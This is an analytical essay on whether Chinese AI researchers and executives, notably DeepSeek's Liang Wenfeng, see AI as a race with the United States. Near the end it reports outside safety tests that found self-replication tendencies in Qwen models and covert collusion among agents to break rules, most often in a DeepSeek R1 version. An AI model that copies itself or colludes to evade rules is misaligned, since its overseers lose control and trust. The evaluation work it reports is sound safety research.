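Some researchers in Beijing fear that the rivalry with the United States could itself cause a "Chernobyl moment", a disaster bad enough to change how the world sees AI. WIRED's Will Knight reported this in *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, after attending the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, which opened on 12 June 2026. Sessions there covered humanoid robots and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors.

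This fear does not fit well with Xue's denial. Anyone who objects to the rivalry because it could cause an accident must believe that it is real and is already pushing developers to take risks. Knight's sources were speaking to an American magazine at a conference where AI safety was on the programme, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese researchers.

Journalists sometimes supply the word "race" themselves. On the day the conference opened, the South China Morning Post published Vincent Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026), about self-improving AI. Its summary describes Chinese developers as trying to close a "gap", which presents them as catching up.

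Scholars of international relations make up much of the Chinese commentary on the race, and foreign readers can easily mistake them for AI scientists. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, is typical. Chen Qingrui's (2026) article in the Party-run Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes him warning that an American winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build. Xin added that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. The first point is about shared risk and the second is about China's right to catch up. Xin is qualified to discuss American policy, but his view is no evidence of whether researchers in Chinese laboratories think they are racing.

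Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) publishes similar work. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting recalled that Chinese, American and European scientists and officials nodded gravely as Geoffrey Hinton warned a Shanghai conference that AI might threaten human survival. Dong saw "a profound paradox" in AI governance behind this apparent consensus.

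Not all academics with an interest in foreign affairs reject the race, however, and the strongest race language comes from one of them. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose* (Laura Zhou, 2026) reports the view of an academic, apparently a scholar of international affairs at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, that China must overhaul the way it innovates or risk a decline in its power, which could even weaken its position on Taiwan. This is race framing in nearly the strict sense, since it treats the outcome as decisive for national power. But the academic was arguing for better innovation, and it's not clear that they wanted less caution about safety.

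### Replies to the American slowdown proposals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. According to a Reuters report that Chen cites, Amodei also wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could while preserving American companies' lead over China. A Chinese scientist who rejected this proposal was therefore rejecting both a slower pace and an arrangement that would keep China permanently behind.

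China's Foreign Ministry answered on 14 September by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". State media then quoted experts who agreed. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, presented both sides of the American debate as ways to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) relied on interviews with technology analysts and attributed the calls to an ulterior motive, the companies' wish to stay dominant. These articles are good evidence of the line Beijing wanted to spread, but poor evidence about scientists because they quote hardly any.

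The New York Times reported more general doubt that month. According to Andrei Mamaev's summary for the Russian outlet Vesti (2026), the newspaper said that people in China may hear warnings of an AI apocalypse as typical Western talk or as a trick to stop Chinese companies from overtaking American ones. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with the reaction in the Chinese press.

"The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by people from leading Chinese universities and technology companies, explores how increasingly autonomous AI systems could come to refine their own abilities. CNA covered it on 18 September in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* (2026). Writing about a route to self-improving AI doesn't cross the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but it suggests that many capable Chinese researchers are interested in pursuing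 something the red line's signatories considered dangerous.

The best evidence of what senior technical figures thought of a slowdown comes from a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published essays saying their companies had slowed some of their work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Tasneem Kanchwala, 2026) both retell a South China Morning Post report of the discussion.

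Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He did not want restrictions to hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". But he accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, which is close to endorsing a red line.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to the people making the proposal. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Civil aviation is a demanding standard, because regulators do not let an airliner carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe.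 Gong also called AI a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He disagrees directly with Zeng, who doubts that the engineers know how to keep the most powerful systems under control.

Xue, who moderated the session, was more cautious than either. He warned that the companies behind the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's position, because rules aimed only at systems that exceed their design will come too late if nobody can identify those systems beforehand.

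None of the three spoke of beating the United States, as far as these accounts show, and Gao said that conflict would hurt both countries. They saw room for cooperation on incident reporting. Their objections to slowing down concerned the value of development and who gets to decide. Those objections are compatible with the idea that China is catching up, but don't depend on the idea that it is in a race.

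It is hard to know how much of this was conviction. Gao and Gong were repeating the Foreign Ministry's position, more politely and in more detail. Warning about AI's dangers had also become politically safe. In mid-November the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down (Jacques Thibodeau, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The published accounts of the Hong Kong session contain no call for China itself to slow down. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), leaves out the argument over pace.

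### Surveys

There appears to be no representative survey of Chinese AI scientists on whether they see AI as a race with the United States. The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey of students at elite universities, including Tsinghua, which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published as *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?*

In that survey, 60.7 per cent of respondents believed AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. About 26 per cent thought it would be developed safely whatever the level of cooperation. Surveillance was the students' greatest worry about AI, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. They were more concerned about nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as threats to humanity than about AI.

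The students leaned towards seeing AI as a shared risk but were not especially frightened. The survey is more than two years old, however, and predates DeepSeek's R1, the American slowdown proposals and Xi's remarks on loss of control. Students at elite universities are also neither AI scientists nor typical of the Chinese public. And their answers about cooperation don't show whether they think China and the United States are racing, since someone could believe that the two countries are racing and, for that reason, that AI will not be safe unless they cooperate.

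*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a more recent article in AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 pieces from mainland Chinese media about four Western essays on advanced AI. One of the essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", argues at length that the United States must stay ahead of China. The Chinese coverage generally treated the safety arguments as urgent and credible, but it often avoided discussing competition between the two countries and the Party's control. Chinese scientists work under similar pressures, so the subject's sensitivity may partly explain why few of them talk publicly about a race.

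## What the heads of Chinese AI companies say and do

The people who run Chinese AI companies have more direct control than academics over how fast China builds advanced AI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public, but three long sources record his views: two interviews for Chinese business readers, from May 2023 and July 2024, and a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026.

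### Liang Wenfeng in 2023 and 2024

Liang gave the first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), as his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was setting up DeepSeek. The interviewer asked why a fund would build large AI models. Liang replied that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, so for them the question was "how, not why". He said his main motive was curiosity. One conjecture he wanted to test was that human thinking is essentially a language process, in which case human-like AGI might emerge from language models.

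He mentioned OpenAI as the leading company, whose published methods others could follow, but did not describe a contest between China and the United States. He planned to share most of DeepSeek's results so that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology.

Liang talked much more about how China compares with other countries in the second interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says that people often describe China as one or two years behind, but that the real gap is "the difference between originality and imitation", and that China will always be a follower unless this changes. He complains that Chinese companies spent thirty years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad, and he wants China to contribute instead of free-riding.

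Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the international leaders to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. He said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem for DeepSeek, but money never had been. He expected AGI in two, five or ten years.

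Liang described open release as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", which earned respect and attracted talented people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race against the United States, because a developer who wanted a decisive lead over the Americans would not publish the methods that produced it. He seems to have wanted Chinese engineers to be recognised as equals in a shared technical community.

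ChinaTalk observed that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. But in the paper on its first language model, the company said that it recognised the importance of safety and that a helpful AI must share human values.

### The leaked investor meeting

In spring 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding. Liang spoke to the investors online for nearly four hours on 20 May, and a transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Neither he nor DeepSeek has authenticated it, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it reported on the leak in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

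Several pieces of evidence suggest that the transcript is mostly genuine. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a "four-hour meeting" with investors weeks before the transcript appeared. A second Chinese outlet, Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), published its own lightly edited version. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, found that the transcript's pricing rule, under which DeepSeek recovers the cost of its hardware in ten months, fits a profit margin the company disclosed in 2025. According to Fan and Li's sources, DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of his comments, although a forgery could also have frustrated him. Speech-recognition software garbled some names, so it is risky to rely heavily on any single word.

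Liang's remarks to investors are informative because he was not trying to reassure foreign governments or the public, and misleading his funders would have been risky. Officials may still have heard the remarks, since a state AI investment fund was one of the investors. Because Liang had a reason to sound confident about DeepSeek's prospects, his admissions of weakness deserve more trust than his promises.

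Liang made several such admissions. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes, seen by Zhang, that put DeepSeek about 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has used about a twentieth of their compute and aims to narrow the gap to three to six months. The Chinese transcript is less precise. In the same answer, Liang also mentions 6 to 12 months, then settles on one to two years.

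These figures need not conflict with his 2024 estimate that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the leaders, because the two estimates measure different things. In 2024 he compared the compute needed to get the same result at the same time, and in 2026 he described results that came a year or more later. Repeating a result usually takes fewer resources than achieving it first, especially when others have published some of the methods.

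Liang attributed every other difference with the United States, including in talent, to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. He said the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters (the parts of a model that work on each piece of text), while China's most advanced have tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new money on compute. Liang thought it unrealistic to overtake the Americans in every area while the compute gap remained so large, though DeepSeek might pass them in a few chosen ones.

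Export controls have not cut DeepSeek off from American chips. Liang told the investors that almost all the machines he was buying were Nvidia's. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips, but that larger internet companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### AI that helps to build AI

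Liang expects AGI to arrive gradually. In the translation published by The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, he says the process "has no critical point, but it is non-linear". A model that makes DeepSeek's researchers more productive helps them finish the next model sooner, which in turn helps them more. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal without any single moment when machines take over.

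DeepSeek already chooses its priorities this way. Liang said each new model's first goal is to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because that is the fastest route to AGI. The main obstacle is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. He admitted nobody, including DeepSeek, had found a method that really worked.

This appears to be within the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which allows such work with explicit human approval and assistance. Liang said the AI was not yet working autonomously, "only in tandem with people".

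Liang's plans for later are harder to reconcile with the rule. Once models can learn continually, he expects them to carry out research and develop their own successors. He hopes they will then build the technology for robots, so that his staff won't have to. DeepSeek could still approve each step, but there might be little human assistance left. If the change is as gradual as Liang predicts, there may be no obvious point at which the company should stop and check whether it has broken the rule.

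ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. The investors had come to hear about returns, but Liang opened with a long account of his company's vision and its goodwill towards the world, and he could naturally have mentioned the risks there. The date may also matter a little, since Xi did not call for measures against loss of control until July. The silence suggests that safety was not an important part of how Liang explained DeepSeek's purpose to investors, though it doesn't prove that he thinks AGI is safe.

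### Catch-up or race

Some of what Liang said sounds like racing. He wants to shorten DeepSeek's delay to a few months, and told the investors that he would be delighted to spend all their money on chips within half a year. He is using AI to speed up AI research, and he gave no reason to hold back. ChinaTalk also noted that he spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing Chinese chips.

However, seeing AI development as a race requires believing that the winner gains something enormous and lasting, and Liang argued against this at length. He said that developers would differ mainly in cost, timing and user experience, and that none would make windfall profits. In his view, a company that wanted 5 per cent of the world's economic output would lose to one content with 1 per cent. He thought OpenAI had once believed it could monopolise the field, and he expected Chinese challengers to undercut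 it.

He was talking about companies. He didn't say that a country might dominate even if no company does, and his conduct doesn't suggest that he believes this. He intends to keep releasing DeepSeek's models openly, probably including the strongest, and offered to help even Chinese rivals such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce its work. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. He didn't sound to ChinaTalk as if he were racing against time.

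Liang is therefore better described as trying to catch up than as racing. This should only mildly comfort someone worried about safety. Liang said that he saw no limit to the gains from making models larger, and that only a shortage of compute stopped DeepSeek from doing so. His apparent patience may be due in large part to that shortage, and if American export controls ended, he would presumably build bigger models as fast as he could. He is also committed to open release, whereas the IDAIS signatories in London wanted developers to delay the open release of models with dangerous cyber abilities.

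### Tang, Lin, Yao and Yang

Other technical leaders compared China with the United States at AGI-Next, a forum that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the discussion. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned against concluding from China's open-weight releases that China had passed America. He said that most of the best American models were closed and that "our gap might still be widening".

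The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question and answered 20 per cent, which he considered very optimistic. He guessed that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute. American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet existing commitments.

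Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought China's chances of leading in AI were quite high. He thought China could quickly reproduce any discovery and often improve on it, as it had in electric vehicles. To lead, it would need better lithography machines (the equipment that prints circuits onto chips), a stronger market for business software, and more people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas.

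The speakers talked about catching up. The question was which company would lead, and nobody said, at least in the translated half, that leading would give China lasting power over the United States. The admissions of weakness are fairly credible because Zhipu had just gone public and its chief scientist had no commercial reason to say that the gap might be growing. But speakers also stood to gain from stressing a gap. Tang suggested that the government could help give talented researchers more time for innovation, and the moderator ended by calling for more capital and compute.

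Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, came closest to addressing the case for slowing down. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model, about why people should keep developing AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang acknowledged that people were afraid, but his reason for continuing did not involve the United States, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself address it.

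Zhang Bo, the veteran Tsinghua scientist, closed the forum with a milder message. He said that people running companies might not need to think about something as distant as conscious machines, but that they had to consider alignment and governance. He thought the most important task was to govern researchers and users rather than the machines.

DeepSeek has also issued a warning, but about job losses. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, its senior researcher Chen Deli urged AI companies to act as whistle-blowers about them. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, found this notable because the company rarely speaks publicly and Beijing had spent years trying to suppress the topic. Chen's warning may therefore have taken more independence than a general remark about keeping AI under control. It is also some evidence that people at DeepSeek think about harm, although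 unemployment is a very different problem from a system that nobody can shut down.

### Pledges and tests

Zhipu has made the most demanding promise of any company discussed here. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing its framework, the Paris summit of February 2025. Its signature is still evidence that its leaders accept the principle of stopping, but it doesn't show that they have worked out when they would stop.

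The domestic pledge that Alibaba and Tencent signed is also voluntary. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks but has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell what it looked for or whether it would have delayed a model that did badly. Unpublished tests are better than none, but rivals and foreign governments can't rely on them.

Some of the most useful published evidence comes from an outside tester, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests of leading models Clark (2025) summarised in *Import AI 422*. The testers found the greatest risk of uncontrolled replication in Alibaba's Qwen and Qwen3 models, which they described as having intermediate capability and insufficient safety constraints. Some more powerful models showed little tendency to copy themselves. This suggests that the problem was not simply a result of greater ability, and that Alibaba could have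 done more to prevent it.

In a separate simulation, the testers looked for AI agents secretly working together to break the rules. They found a small amount of this behaviour, most often in a version of DeepSeek's R1. These experiments used artificial settings, and both companies have since released newer models, so the results don't show how their current systems behave. Still, the Chinese evaluators were willing to name prominent Chinese developers when their models performed badly.

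### Whether the companies are racing to AGI

Analysts have long disagreed about how seriously Chinese companies take AGI. Many American specialists used to insist that China was not really trying to build it, and Thompson cites the leaked DeepSeek transcript as one reason they have become less confident. Martin Chorzempa, who takes the companies' ambitions more seriously than most, pointed to earnings calls in which other developers talk about unleashing recursive self-improvement. Companies use earnings calls to impress shareholders, so these statements are weaker evidence than Liang's plans for spending his investors' money.

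Matt Sheehan describes a government with broader interests. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge range of industries, and that China's biggest recent AI policy, the "AI+" plan, is about combining AI with fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. Sheehan also called AI by far the technology that China's leaders care about most. But he said that Americans tend to judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer, while the leadership in Beijing does not start with AGI as the standard.

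Chorzempa and Sheehan mostly talk about different people, so they can both be right. Liang can pursue AGI in a country whose leaders are more interested in factories. He told his investors that the government wouldn't give him a single cent, although the state AI fund had put in 1 billion of the 50 billion yuan. ChinaTalk warned against taking his remark literally, given how much power the Party has over any Chinese company. The leadership's views could still decide how far he gets, especially if Chinese chips remain scarce and officials influence who receives them.

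Zilan Qian's account of Chinese researchers who expect AGI to come through robots fits some of these leaders better than others. Lin hopes AI will direct robots to run laboratory experiments, because an AI that works only on a computer can't get the physical feedback it needs. Yao expects AI that learns by itself to develop gradually. But Liang puts robots last. He told the investors that building general intelligence by hand was tiring and labour-intensive, and that it would be much easier to solve continual learning first and let AI do the rest. His route looks a lot like a slower version of the software-driven one that Qian associates with Silicon Valley.

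Qian attributes the difference partly to China having a deep supply chain for robots but too few chips, while America has the reverse. Liang fits this explanation poorly, because he is short of chips but has still chosen the route that needs them.

Brookings describes the competition as several races that China is running at once, so a company can be far behind in one and ahead in another. Liang expects China to produce AI in the largest volume and at the lowest price, as it has with many manufactured goods, while America keeps the most capable models. DeepSeek is competing hard on price, and its main competitors include other Chinese companies. This price competition could reduce spending on safety, and an agreement with the United States about superintelligence would do little to slow it.
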